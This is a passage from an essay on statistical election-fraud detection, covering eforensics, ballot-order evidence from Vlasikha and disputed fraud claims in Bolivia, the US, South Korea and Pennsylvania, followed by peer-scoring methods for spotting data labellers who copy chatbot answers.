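The 2023 paper nevertheless reported irregularities. Small units again had unusually high turnout and support for President Erdoğan, although only narrowly outside the accepted range. In a new test, the researchers compared Erdoğan's second-round share at each ballot box with the combined share that he and Sinan Oğan, an eliminated candidate who had endorsed him, received in the first round two weeks earlier. After they allowed for the typical change across the country, large swings towards Erdoğan were more common than large swings away from him, especially in remote areas. Assuming that swings in the two directions should have been equally large, the researchers estimated that he gained 342,000 excess votes, or 0.64%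 of the total. He won by more than four points, so these votes would not have changed the result.

This last estimate depends on honest swings being symmetrical, which is a stronger assumption than the stuffing test needs. Honest swings could be asymmetrical if Oğan's voters followed his advice in some places and ignored it in others, or if remote communities moved together towards the likely winner.

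### eforensics: sorting individual precincts

The Klimek model estimates how many polling stations had fraud, and Mebane's eforensics model tries to identify which ones. Ferrari, McAlister and Mebane (2018), in *Developments in Positive Empirical Models of Election Frauds*, describe eforensics as a finite mixture model, which treats the data as a mix of several groups with no record of which item belongs to which group. The model needs three numbers from each precinct: eligible voters, votes cast and votes for the leading candidate. An analyst can add information about each precinct, such as its county, to allow for regional differences in turnout and support.

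Each precinct belongs to one of three hidden, or latent, classes: no fraud, incremental fraud or extreme fraud. The model links the reported figures to the true ones with two equations:

Reported abstention rate = (1 − τ)(1 − m)

Leader's votes ÷ eligible voters = τν + m(1 − τ) + sτ(1 − ν)

Here τ is true turnout, ν is the leader's true vote share, m is the fraction of non-voters recorded as voting for the leader, and s is the fraction of opponents' votes moved to the leader. Both m and s are zero in the first class, low to moderate in the second, and high in the third.

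We can't determine these unknowns from a single precinct's numbers. A turnout of 80% might be genuine, or true turnout might be 60%, with half of the non-voters counted as having voted. To distinguish these cases, the model assumes that true turnout and support follow regular distributions across precincts, after adjusting for any information about place. A precinct that would be an outlier in the honest group may fit well in a fraudulent one, so each precinct's classification depends on the data from the others.

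The software estimates everything together with a Bayesian method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. It draws many possible sets of values for the unknowns, favouring those that explain the data well. If a precinct falls into the incremental class in 60% of the draws, its estimated probability of incremental fraud is 60%. An invented example shows the arithmetic behind such a figure:

| Class | Share of all precincts | Relative fit to this precinct's results | Product | Probability |
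|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fraud | 0.78 | 1 | 0.78 | 39% |
| Incremental fraud | 0.20 | 6 | 1.20 | 60% |
| Extreme fraud | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1% |

This precinct naturally belongs in the incremental class. But if only 5% of all precincts were in that class and 93% had no fraud, the same results would give a 24% chance of incremental fraud, and the precinct would belong in the no-fraud class.

The model then estimates how many votes in each suspect precinct are manufactured, meaning they should have been abstentions, and how many are stolen, meaning they should have gone to someone else. Adding these across all precincts gives the total number of fraudulent votes. Mebane's 2024 slides for the National Press Foundation, a journalism training organisation, include three examples. The stolen votes and percentages below are calculated from his totals.

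| | Uganda 2006 | Uganda 2011 | Ohio 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precincts or polling stations | 19,750 | 23,827 | 11,364 |
| Incremental fraud | 4,092 | 3,921 | 1,924 |
| Extreme fraud | 533 | 447 | 5 |
| Manufactured votes | 174,188 | 225,495 | 79,378 |
| Stolen votes | 187,875 | 87,062 | 98,496 |
| Total "fraudulent" votes | 362,063 | 312,556 | 177,874 |
| Share of leader's reported votes | 8.8% | 5.7% | 6.4% |

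By this measure, Ohio's result was slightly more "fraudulent" than Uganda's in 2011, but Ferrari and colleagues accept that strategic voting can be hard to distinguish from fraud. In *His model was built to detect voter fraud*, Walker and Huseman (2026) report that ten experts they consulted all doubted that the model can detect fraud accurately in US elections.

Mebane's main evidence for the model comes from court decisions, which were made separately from it. In France in 2017, Mexico in 2006 and Uganda in 2006, places with more estimated fraud were more likely to have had their results annulled or complaints upheld. But the relationship in Uganda is too weak to identify individual stations with fraud. In Mebane's regression, the chance that a court had upheld a complaint was about 1.6% at a station with no estimated fraudulent votes and 2.4% at one with 100. Courts confirmed malpractice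 at 355 stations, while the model put 4,625 in its two fraud classes. Fraud at some of the other stations in those classes may have gone unproven, so we can't tell from these counts how many were false alarms.

Koenig compared eforensics with other methods, using about 5,600 reports of violations that Russian citizens sent to GOLOS, an election-monitoring group, in 2011 and 2012. A machine-learning model used 14 statistical indicators to predict which districts had reports of fraud. It relied most on Rozenas's round-number method, whole-number turnout and the excess in the ratio between turnout and votes. The eforensics estimates were among the indicators it used least. But the differences were fairly small, and Koenig's preferred sample had only 218 district results. The model correctly classified 66% of the 44 results in its test set. These findings modestly support looking at turnout and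 votes together, but they give little reason to prefer the more elaborate eforensics model.

### Nine polling stations with physical evidence

Citizens' reports and court rulings leave most polling stations unchecked. Podlazov and Makarov (2025), in *Dual approach to proving electoral fraud via statistics and forensics*, had physical evidence from every polling station in a small election, which makes their study the strongest check on fraud statistics described here. Their tests use the order of the ballots instead of turnout and vote share, so they support the general idea of detecting fraud from patterns in voting data, but not the fingerprint plot or eforensics in particular.

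The election took place in September 2024 in Vlasikha, a restricted-access town near Moscow that serves the headquarters of Russia's nuclear missile force. Over three days, residents voted for a 15-member council, either online or at nine polling stations. At the end of each of the first two days, officials sealed that day's paper ballots in numbered security bags and locked them in a safe. On the third day, they opened the bags and read out every ballot.

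Candidates and observers photographed the bags and recorded the counts. When the investigators compared the pictures, they found changes to the seals at seven stations. At one of these, someone had replaced a bag with a duplicate that had forged signatures and the same supposedly unique number. The pictures were inconclusive at an eighth station and showed no tampering at the ninth. The investigators concluded that someone had opened at least 11 bags at night and probably replaced the ballots inside.

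A bundle of replacement ballots should leave long runs of identical votes in the count, unless somebody shuffles it thoroughly. The null model is that each ballot is independent of the one before. If a candidate appears on a fraction p of n ballots, the chance of a run of at least s consecutive votes for that candidate is at most about

[1 + (1 − p)(n − s)] × p^s

At station 220, one candidate appeared on 164 of 346 ballots, including 41 in a row. If the ballots were in random order, the formula gives a probability of less than one in 100 billion for a run that long. A second test checks whether the votes switch between "for" and "against" a candidate less often than expected by chance. This test can still detect a bundle of ballots after partial shuffling.

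Podlazov and Makarov report that the statistical and physical evidence agreed at eight of the nine stations, indicating fraud at seven and no fraud at one. At the ninth, station 220, the pictures were inconclusive. Its count contained three blocks of identical ballots, and 129 ballots in total backed the same five candidates. The bag from the first day had also held 129 ballots.

The agreement depended partly on the cut-off the researchers chose and on a test they added later. The table below applies different cut-offs to their results from the two original tests, corrected for the number of candidates. It treats station 220 as fraudulent.

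| Flag if the probability is below | Fraudulent stations flagged | Honest station flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 of 8 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 of 8 | No |
| 1 in a billion | 5 of 8 | No |

No cut-off in the table separates all eight fraudulent stations from the honest one. The honest station had a probability of 0.6% on the second test, perhaps because real ballots are not quite independent. The results at station 217, where officials had mixed the ballots before counting, were only slightly more suspicious. The researchers added a third test to detect fraud there, which looked for ballots supporting all five of the station's leading candidates. The result was extremely improbable at station 217 and unremarkable at the honest station. The test is sensible, but the researchers introduced it after the first two had missed a station with damaged seals, so it needs checking on another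 election.

Ballot counts from the same district support their account. At the honest station, only six ballots backed all five winners, an unusual combination of four United Russia candidates and one from another party. At the two neighbouring stations, 176 and 175 ballots did, close to the 181 and 177 ballots from the first two days. Ordinary political differences between the stations don't plausibly explain this gap.

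Vlasikha was a favourable setting because the fraudsters used bundles of nearly identical ballots, officials read the votes aloud in order, and people with a strong interest in the result recorded almost everything. Most published election results, by contrast, contain only totals. The evidence was not blind or fully independent, since Makarov belonged to the town's election commission and opposition candidates helped to transcribe the counts. The study also had only one honest station, too few to estimate the false alarm rate usefully.

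Turnout would have been of little help in detecting this fraud, because replacing one ballot with another could shift a station's vote share without changing the number of ballots. Label data usually have no obvious equivalent of turnout to use in a fingerprint plot of raters, but they may preserve the order in which a rater labeled items.

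## The case against: false alarms in election forensics

Digit tests, fingerprint plots and eforensics all compare election results with a null model of honest voting. When the results don't fit, somebody may have cheated, or the model may have left out something ordinary. Critics argue that a test can show that a pattern is unusual but not why, and that normal politics produces the same patterns as fraud. Mebane agrees, and said in Scientific American's *What Does a Crooked Election Look Like* before the 2018 US midterms that an analyst can see when a pattern looks unusual, "but you can't tell why."

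Some alarms arise because the analyst made a mistake and the pattern isn't there. Eggers, Garro and Grimmer (2021), in *No evidence for systematic voter fraud*, therefore ask whether a suspicious pattern is a fact and, if so, whether it is anomalous.

### Bolivia, 2019

In October 2019 Evo Morales, Bolivia's left-wing president, was seeking a fourth term and needed a ten-point lead to avoid a runoff. On election night the electoral authority reported that he led by 7.87 points, with about 83% of voting booths counted. It then published no new results for almost 24 hours. When it resumed, his lead was 10.15 points.

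The Organization of American States (OAS), which had observers in the country, expressed "deep concern and surprise" at the change. Its final audit report described "a massive and unexplainable surge in the final 5% of the vote count." The implied theory was that officials saw Morales falling short and added votes at booths they had not yet processed.

Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2022), in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud*, worked out what an honest count should have looked like. The preliminary count had three steps:

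1. At each booth, voters whom the authority had picked at random counted the paper ballots and filled in a tally sheet.
2. An operator photographed the sheet and sent the picture and the totals through a phone app.
3. Staff at a central office drew sheets at random from those that had arrived, retyped the totals and added each sheet to the count if the two versions matched.

The counters came from the same booth as the voters, so where the voters had little schooling, the counters probably did too, and they took slightly longer. Less-educated Bolivians were also more likely to support Morales. Results came in so fast that, at the busiest time, a ten-minute delay moved a booth from the 36th to the 46th percentile of arrival times. Morales's average lead rose from near zero at the early booths to about 40 points at the last ones, but the trend was much flatter once the researchers adjusted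 for education, region and how rural each area was.

The random draw explains why his share also jumped. Staff stopped checking sheets at 8:07 p.m. and resumed the next day. New sheets kept arriving in the meantime. Suppose that 100 sheets arrive in order, with Morales's share rising steadily from 10.5% on the first to 60% on the last. If staff check the first 50 as they arrive, his share on the 50th is 35%. If they then wait for the other 50 and pick one of those at random, his expected share on that sheet is about 48%, even though nobody has changed any votes.

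The OAS's preliminary report highlighted the jump at the overnight pause, which was real but predictable. The final report instead claimed a jump at the point where staff had verified 95% of the vote, and this jump didn't exist. The OAS drew a smooth line on each side of that point by averaging neighbouring sheets. Where each line meets the point, all the neighbours are on one side, so when the trend is rising, the average comes out too low just before the point and too high just after it, which looks like a jump. Idrobo and colleagues used sloping lines instead, and the gap disappeared. Their formal estimate of the jump was 2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.4 to 7.3.

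The OAS also reported a "striking upward trend" late in the slower, official count. Its analyst had sorted the times alphabetically, so 7:01 p.m. came right after 7:01 a.m. The trend disappeared when the times were put in the right order.

Diego Escobari and Gary Hoover replied with different evidence of fraud. They compared the 2019 election with a 2016 referendum in which voters refused to lift the limit on Morales's terms. His support rose more steeply during the 2019 count, and they attributed 2.88 points of his lead to fraud. They also found that his lead jumped by about 11 points after 95% of sheets had arrived through the app.

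Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2024), in *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia*, answered that the steeper trend could reflect a wider political gap between city and countryside. The jump was even weaker evidence of fraud, because a jump also appeared at the same point in the 2016 vote, which Escobari and Hoover had treated as clean.

This removes the jump as evidence of fraud, but the steeper trend remains ambiguous, and some of the evidence against the election wasn't statistical. Escobari and Hoover cite a review of 1,004 photographs of tally sheets that never entered the preliminary count. Nearly all of them differed from the official figures, and 12% recorded more valid votes than registered voters. Problem sheets would be expected in this group, since staff admitted only sheets whose totals matched, but such discrepancies are a better reason to investigate than a trend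 line. Idrobo and colleagues claim only that the trends can be explained without fraud, not that the election was clean.

By then the accusation had helped force Morales from office. On 10 November 2019, the day the OAS published its preliminary report, Morales agreed to hold new elections. Hours later the heads of the military and police asked him to resign, and he fled to Mexico. Security forces under the interim government killed twenty of his supporters within a week. Morales had already stretched the constitution to run again and the country was polarised, so the OAS's statistics were not the only cause, but his opponents cited them when they demanded that he leave office. In the new election a year later, his former economy minister won in the first round with 55.1% of the vote.

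### United States, 2020

Donald Trump's supporters also treated late-counted votes as suspicious in 2020. In Pennsylvania, Joe Biden took the lead 61 hours after the polls closed, because the state doesn't start processing postal ballots until election day and those ballots lean Democratic. In North Carolina, which processes them in advance, Biden led early and then lost.

Other claims relied on the digits of vote counts. Truth or Fiction's *Does Benford's Law Prove Election Fraud in Biden Votes* traces one to a 7 November article headlined "Joe Biden's votes violate Benford's Law." A version quoted on Skeptics Stack Exchange applied what it called the "Mebane 2nd digit test" to Allegheny County, which contains Pittsburgh.

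Mebane responded within days with a working paper whose title began *Inappropriate Applications of Benford's Law*. Physics World's *Benford's law and the 2020 US presidential election* summarises his explanation that the first digits looked odd because precincts were similar in size and split fairly evenly between two parties.

Mebane also ran his second-digit test and other tools on precinct counts from Allegheny County, Chicago, Milwaukee and Fulton County, Georgia. He concluded that the data "give essentially no evidence that election frauds occurred." Kossovsky and Miller, in *Report on Benford's Law Analysis of 2020 Presidential Election Data*, also found no sign of fraud in the results they examined.

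These negative results add only a little because the second-digit test did so poorly in simulations by Deckert and colleagues. The test's poor performance also weakens the argument by the Heritage Foundation (2024), a conservative think tank, that Benford's law should be kept as one of many tools for checking elections.

Eggers and colleagues reviewed the most prominent statistical claims about the election. Four of them show how the two questions work.

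| Claim | Is it a fact? | Is it anomalous? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden won only one of the 19 counties that had backed every winner since 1980 | Yes | No. Judging by the 2016 results, he should have won one or two |
| In Michigan, the better Trump did on straight-party ballots, the further he lagged on the rest | Yes | No. John McCain's votes in Alabama in 2008 show the same pattern |
| Biden did unusually well in counties with Dominion voting machines | No. After adjusting for the 2016 vote, he did about 0.2 points worse, a difference within chance | – |
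| Absentee ballots in two Democratic counties were suspiciously hostile to Trump | No. The conclusion flips if the counties go into the data in a different order | – |

The pattern cited in the Michigan claim can be expected without fraud. Some voters tick a single box to support all of one party's candidates, while others choose candidates individually. Suppose Trump gets 80% of the single-box votes and 72% of the others in one precinct, and 40% and 44% in another. His share among individual choosers is 8 points lower in the first precinct and 4 points higher in the second, so he appears to lose votes where he is strongest. But both figures are imperfect measures of his local popularity, and when one is very high, the other will usually be less extreme. The claim's author expected no relationship between Trump's single-box share and the gap between the two shares, but it would have been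 surprising to find none.

Another claim reached the Supreme Court, in a lawsuit by Texas. Charles Cicchetti, an expert for the state, put the chance of a legitimate Biden victory at less than one in a quadrillion. He had tested whether Biden and Hillary Clinton had the same expected number of votes in a given state. In Arizona, Biden received about 1.65 million votes in 2020 and Clinton about 1.07 million in 2016. The gap was 477 standard errors, when anything above about two is conventionally significant, but it shows only that more people voted for Biden than for Clinton.

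Eggers and colleagues applied the same test to other states and years back to 1960. It rejected the hypothesis of equal support in 1,488 of 1,498 cases. Unless almost every state election in that period was fraudulent, the test's false alarm rate is close to 100%.

Trump's legal challenges failed, but in a December 2020 survey, more than 75% of Republican voters saw merit in claims like the one that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. It's hard to say how much of this belief came from statistical arguments, since many of these voters also heard the accusation from Trump.

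### South Korea, 2020

Mebane had rejected other people's misuse of his digit test in the United States, but his own analysis of a South Korean election was also disputed. Shortly after the April 2020 parliamentary election, he posted a working paper that applied eforensics to the results. Votebeat's *A warning from Korea* (2026) recounts that he estimated a significant share of the winning party's votes may have been "fraudulent." Politicians and online commentators used the paper to argue that the election was stolen. The country's Supreme Court investigated and found no evidence of misconduct.

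Mebane's paper had problems before he fitted a model. He got the data from a "secret person" with an anonymous email address, and wrote that about 100,000 votes and a whole constituency appeared to be missing. He didn't check his understanding of the country's system for reporting results with Korean officials because, he said, he couldn't speak Korean. Local politicians and academics said he had misunderstood the system.

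Much of what Korean sceptics found suspicious could be explained by differences between people who vote early and people who vote on election day. Minseong Kim studied four elections from 2020 to 2025 and notes that early votes cast in precincts consistently favour the Democratic Party more than same-day votes do. Kim applied several tests, including a last-digit test and a second-digit test adjusted by simulation, and found no systematic pattern of large-scale manipulation.

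Mebane had warned that the model's frauds "may or may not be results of malfeasance and bad actions," but this warning was lost in translation. Inbok Rhee, a political scientist at Yonsei University in Seoul, told Votebeat that the Korean words people used for "fraud" strongly imply deliberate wrongdoing.

More than 30,000 people signed a petition for a full recount, and election authorities counted ballots by hand in 2024 partly to address such doubts. Kuk, Lee and Rhee later tested how this kind of research affects voters in *Does Exposure to Election Fraud Research Undermine Confidence in Elections*, a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample. According to Votebeat, people exposed to a prominent foreign academic's hypothetical claim of likely fraud were more inclined to believe fraud had occurred, less confident in the election and more supportive of an investigation.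 In a summary hosted by Michigan State University, the researchers caution that the effects may differ elsewhere. Where fraud is real, such claims could encourage people to monitor elections.

Mebane eventually took the paper down without a public explanation. He told Votebeat that he had recognised some errors and decided not to spend time fixing them, saying it was "just a working paper".

Still, Korean election data are not always reliable. In July 2026, investigators said they had found signs that officials entered false turnout figures during that June's local elections, apparently to fix an error (Financial News, 2026). A good test might flag those figures even if nobody had tried to change who won.

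### Pennsylvania, 2024

Trump won Pennsylvania in 2024 by 120,266 votes. In April 2025 the Election Truth Alliance (ETA), a new nonprofit that believed something was wrong with the result, asked Mebane to look at the data. Walker and Huseman report that he was wary of the group but thought the data would be useful for his students and a book. By early May he had produced a working paper.

The paper's estimates vary greatly. The figures below come from ETA's summary, reproduced in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Expert on voter fraud finds evidence of serious fraud in Pennsylvania* (2025), and the last column is calculated from them. "Malevolent" votes are those the analysis attributes to manipulation rather than to a possible mixture of manipulation and voters' own strategic behaviour.

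| Estimate | Votes | Compared with Trump's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, all "fraudulent" votes | 225,440 | 187% |
| Main model, malevolent votes | 111,088 | 92% |
| With extra county adjustments, all "fraudulent" votes | 210,392 | 175% |
| With extra county adjustments, malevolent votes | 88,600 | 74% |
| Most conservative analysis, malevolent votes | 25,374 | 21% |

The comparison with the margin is rough because a false vote added for Trump increases his lead by one, while a vote switched from Kamala Harris to him increases it by two. Even if every vote in the last row had been switched, Trump would still have won after they were all returned to Harris.

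ETA announced that Mebane's findings corroborated its own and asked supporters to lobby for hand counts. In November 2025 it sued Pennsylvania's chief election official and three counties, citing his work. A judge dismissed the case but allowed ETA to refile, and its new complaint in August 2026 didn't mention Mebane. By then ETA had written to officials in at least six states. In Wayne County, Michigan, its co-founder Nathan Taylor suggested that someone might have tampered with votes through the election system. A local clerk replied that the group had largely ignored socioeconomic differences, according to the Daily Press's *Disputed data, familiar claims* (2026).

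The most likely innocent explanation in Pennsylvania is Republican enthusiasm. In nearly every county, registered Republicans turned out at higher rates than registered Democrats. A precinct with many enthusiastic Trump voters will have both high turnout and a high Trump share, the pattern eforensics associates with ballot stuffing. Mebane acknowledged this possibility seven pages into the paper, writing that "maybe most or almost all" of the votes in one large category were false positives.

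Pennsylvania also checked the count directly. The Department of State's *Post-Election Audits Confirm Accuracy of 2024 General Election* describes two audits before certification, including a random sample in each county, and both supported the reported results. Mebane's paper didn't address these audits. The party that lost the presidential race had appointed the state's chief election official. Marc Meredith, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that thousands of manufactured or stolen votes could have escaped all this scrutiny.

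As in Korea, Mebane hadn't checked the data with election officials. He had used ETA's copy without knowing that the state offered the same data. Outside experts found obvious problems in the data, and Votebeat found further errors in how he had interpreted it. He acknowledged Votebeat's finding and revised his list of precincts with "extreme fraud." The earlier version of the paper had singled out Philadelphia and Huntingdon counties for malevolent distortions. The revised version named Philadelphia and Bradford instead, without explaining the change. The earlier version remained on his website.

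Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, read the paper and an earlier description of eforensics and wrote, "I still can't figure out what they're trying to do," as quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *More on election fraud claims in Pennsylvania*. He added that he probably wouldn't have been reading the papers without Mebane's name on them.

Mebane stands by the model as a valid but "imperfect" measure of fraud. He says his critics haven't seen his whole case, which he plans to publish in the book, and that he isn't responsible for what ETA says. Kirill Kalinin, a former doctoral student of his, called the original paper "balanced" and blamed ETA for stripping out its caveats. That is a fair criticism of ETA's press releases, but the caveats don't correct the headline figure of 225,440, because the paper offers no reliable way to work out how much of it to remove.

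### Testing eforensics on clean elections

Meredith, Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Michael Alvarez of the California Institute of Technology ran eforensics on simulated elections created without fraud. The model's fraud estimates were still similar to those in Mebane's Pennsylvania paper. Meredith says this happens because the model labels a precinct fraudulent whenever turnout and support for the winner are both disproportionately high.

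Mebane told Walker and Huseman that the result was "no surprise." He argued that a simulation without deliberate fraud may still contain strong mobilisation or strategic voting, which the model may count as "eforensics frauds." He defines fraud as malevolent distortion of voters' intentions, but includes distortions that don't come from malicious or improper acts. Alvarez objected that nobody else uses the word that way. Under Mebane's definition, the simulated elections may not be false alarms, but then a large estimate can't show whether somebody cheated, which is what ETA and others wanted to know.

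Mebane prefers to check the model against the findings of courts and election authorities, but those findings can't show how often the model flags places where nothing went wrong.

Kim (2026), in *Fraud Detection Without Specificity*, measured this on a much larger scale, using South Korean general and presidential elections from 2002 to 2025. The procedure was as follows:

1. Take a set of real results, such as the early votes in one election.
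2. Create two artificial sets by different methods. Each has the same distribution of turnout and the same distribution of vote shares as the real set, but no mechanism for adding or moving votes.
3. Fit eforensics separately to the real results and the artificial ones.
4. Compare the amounts of fraud that the model reports.

Kim repeated this for two levels of aggregation and up to five channels of voting, running the model 228 times in total. The artificial data contained no fraud, but the model classified between 5% and 31% of units as fraudulent. In the worst case, it estimated 8.7 million fraudulent votes.

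The model did just as badly on the real results, because its estimates closely followed those for the artificial, fraud-free data. Across 58 pairs of real and artificial data, the two estimates of the share of fraudulent units had a correlation of 0.98, so a straight line based on the fraud-free estimates would account for 96% of the variation in the real ones. The largest estimates from real data came from presidential elections between 2002 and 2012, before the country had early voting, and they exceeded the estimate for the disputed election of 2020. The model failed in the same way when Kim recoded it to look for fraud in favour of conservatives.

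Kim concludes that correcting for false alarms by subtracting the fraud the model finds in clean data from the fraud it finds in real data would remove almost everything it had detected in these elections. The model's output depends on the shape of the turnout and vote-share distributions, and honest voting can produce the same shapes as fraud.

The correlation is limited evidence because Kim copied those distributions from the real results. If someone had stuffed ballots in a real election, the artificial version would have inherited the inflated turnout, and the two estimates might be similar even if the model were responding to actual fraud. The false alarms in the artificial data are still errors.

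The study also does not show how much fraud eforensics would catch in a country where fraud is widespread. Kalinin said that such methods work "well on autocracies," but added, "I'm not so sure about democracies." That may be right, but a model that flags both voter enthusiasm and ballot stuffing would look accurate wherever ballot stuffing is common.

### The mistakes these cases share

In each dispute, the analysts knew too little about how honest results came about. The OAS overlooked the order in which staff checked tally sheets, and the people who posted Benford charts ignored precinct size. Mebane's Pennsylvania model adjusted for broad differences between counties but not for how well each party got its supporters to vote. None of these details appears in a table of results. Judging from these elections, someone investigating labels would probably face the same problem. A sudden rise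 in "harmful" labels at noon might mean that a rater had started using a script or that the platform had loaded a batch of more harmful conversations.

Several of the claims would also have failed a quick test on an undisputed election. The jump that Escobari and Hoover found was already present in 2016, and Cicchetti's method would have flagged almost every election since 1960. This kind of comparison can be made without a theory of voting, but it requires data known to be clean, or at least a realistic simulation, and researchers have to be willing to drop the test if it flags that data.

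Bolivia also shows the danger of trying one test after another. The OAS and its successors looked for a break at the overnight pause, then at 95% of verified votes, 95% of officially counted votes and 95% of transmitted sheets. Each attempt added another chance of a false alarm. Idrobo and colleagues recommend that observers decide in advance when they will use statistics, rely on established methods, and publish their data and code so that others can find mistakes quickly. This is good advice, and publishing the files did expose the OAS's sorting error. But a method can be established among specialists without anyone having measured its false alarm rate. The established methods that Idrobo and colleagues cite include a guide co-written by Mebane, whose best-known tool is eforensics.

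The word "fraud" made matters worse. A reader who sees 225,440 "fraudulent" votes next to a margin of 120,266 will conclude that fraud decided the election, despite the caveat on page seven. Mebane answered "Because it measures frauds" when Walker and Huseman asked him why he didn't call the votes anomalies instead.

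## A rival approach: scoring each rater against the others

If "harmful" labels jump at noon, an investigator can often find out why by checking how other raters labelled the same conversations. If they also called them harmful, the platform had probably loaded a worse batch. If only one rater did, that rater's work should be examined further. Election analysts can't make this comparison, because ballots are secret and no second group of people votes in the same precinct. They have to work out in theory what an honest result should look like.

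Labels usually carry a rater's ID, and in some projects several raters judge each item. An investigator can then score each rater by how their answers relate to the other raters' answers. This method, called peer scoring, needs neither an answer key nor a theory of honest behaviour. Much of the research on it grew out of a 2005 paper by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser on how to reward honest answers that nobody can check. Peer scoring needs several raters per item, so it can't be used directly on datasets like PRISM, which has one rater per prompt.

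### Simple agreement

The simplest peer score is the share of items on which a rater gives the same label as a randomly chosen colleague. Random clickers score badly, but someone who never reads the items can score well. Suppose two honest raters each mark 5% of comments as toxic, and they overlap on 2% of all comments (the numbers here and in later examples are invented). They agree on 94% of comments, since both call 92% "not toxic". A rater who always answers "not toxic" agrees with each of them on 95%, and so scores higher than they do.

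Zhang and colleagues describe a remedy from 2016 called correlated agreement, which takes how often two raters agree on the same items and subtracts how often their labels would agree if they came from different items. The honest raters agree on 94% of shared comments and would agree on 90.5% of mismatched ones (0.05² + 0.95²), so they score 0.035. The lazy rater agrees with a colleague 95% of the time in both cases and scores 0. On a five-point scale, two labels count as agreeing if raters give them to the same item more often than chance would predict, as they probably would with "A clearly better" and "A slightly better".

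Neither score works well when many raters copy the same AI. Suppose honest raters agree with each other on 70% of items and with a certain chatbot on 65%, while raters who copy the chatbot always agree with each other. A lone copier scores 65%, slightly below the honest raters. But if a fifth of the raters copy, the copiers average 72% and the honest raters 69%. The copiers score higher once they make up more than one in eight raters. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't solve this, because the copiers agree item by item.

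### The Dawid and Skene model

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that gives more weight to reliable raters. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preference labels. They assume that each comparison has a true preference, which nobody observes, and give each rater a confusion matrix. This is a table of how likely the rater is to choose each label, given the true preference. It might look like this:

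| True preference | Rater says A | Rater says tie | Rater says B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Tie | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

This rater usually recognises when A is better but often calls a tie when B is better, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

The method has to estimate the true preferences and the matrices together. It starts from a rough guess, such as the majority vote, and alternates between two steps:

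1. Estimate the true preferences from the matrices. For each comparison, the probability that the true preference is t is proportional to π(t) × C₁(t, y₁) × C₂(t, y₂) × …, where π(t) is how common t is overall and Cⱼ(t, yⱼ) is the chance that rater j gives the label they gave if t is true.
2. Estimate the matrices from the true preferences. For example, the chance that a rater says A when B is true is the share of their B items that they labelled A. If the first step puts an item's probability of B at 20%, it counts as a fifth of a B item.

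Suppose the only two options, A and B, are equally common. One rater, who is right 90% of the time, says A. Two others, who are each right 60% of the time, say B. The products are 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072 for A and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 for B, so A has an 80% probability of being the true preference. In the second step, this item raises the first rater's estimated accuracy relative to the other two, which gives that rater more weight in the next round.

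Each round fits the data at least as well as the last, and the process eventually settles, though not always on the best solution. Huang and colleagues average the diagonal of each matrix (0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 in the table) to get a reliability score. They use these scores to give less weight in training to comparisons that reliable raters disagree about. An investigator could also use them to rank suspects.

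Huang and colleagues' method appears to unfairly penalise a rater who happens to get many ambiguous comparisons, although they say it doesn't. Under their formulas, if the first step leaves an item at 50–50 between A and B, the item counts as half a mistake whichever one the rater chose.

Copying causes a bigger problem, because the method multiplies the raters' probabilities together, which is valid only if their mistakes are independent once the true preference is known. Suppose five raters each have an estimated accuracy of 70%. Two honest raters choose A, and three who copied the same chatbot choose B. The method gives B a 70% probability because it counts the chatbot's answer three times. The second step then raises the copiers' estimated accuracy and lowers the honest raters'. If this happens on enough items, the estimated "truth" drifts towards the chatbot's answers, and the method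 starts to rate the honest raters as unreliable.

### Subtracting what the AI would have said

The requester, meaning the company that ordered the labels, can also ask a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues use this fact in a method they call conditioned correlated agreement, which they presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025). The score measures how much two raters' labels have in common beyond what both share with the AI. It works as follows:

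1. The requester has an AI label the items, or a sample of them, and sorts the items into groups by the AI's label.
2. Within each group, the requester works out which pairs of labels count as agreement, in the same way as for correlated agreement.
3. For each item that a rater labelled, the requester picks a random colleague who also labelled it. The rater gains a point if their labels agree.
4. The requester then picks another item from the same group that the colleague labelled. The rater loses a point if their label on the first item agrees with the colleague's label on the second.
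5. The requester averages the points within each group and combines the groups, weighting each by its share of the items.

As a formula, with k standing for the AI's label:

Score = Σ P(AI says k) × [P(agree on the same item | k) − P(agree on different items | k)]

On items where the requester's AI says A, two honest raters both say A 60% of the time, both say B 20% of the time, and disagree the other 20%. Each rater says A on 70% of these items, which gives the chance figures in the third column.

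| Labels of the two raters | On the same item | On different items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.60 | 0.49 | +0.11 |
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| B and A | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| B and B | 0.20 | 0.09 | +0.11 |

The raters agree on 80% of shared items and would agree on 58% of mismatched ones, so each scores 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22 in this group. They score above zero because they tend to reject the AI's choice on the same items.

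A rater who always repeats the AI says A on every item in this group. An honest colleague says A 70% of the time, so the copier agrees with them 70% of the time whether the two label the same item or different ones, and scores 0.70 − 0.70 = 0. Two copiers agree 100% of the time in both cases and also score 0. A coin-flipper scores 0 as well, because they agree with anyone half the time. The method can therefore detect both AI-copied labels and random ones.

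Partial copying lowers the score in proportion. A rater who copies the AI on a random half of the items scores 0.11 against honest colleagues, and one who copies on a random tenth scores 0.198. Over a few dozen items, 0.198 would be very hard to tell from an honest rater's 0.22.

### Tests on simulated cheats

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on two datasets. One has 3,459 social media comments about political news, which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk marked as hateful, offensive or toxic. Five workers judged each comment, and the average worker judged 73. The other has 10,461 comparisons of two AI answers on a five-point scale. Two ordinary raters and two experts judged each pair, and the average rater judged about 180.

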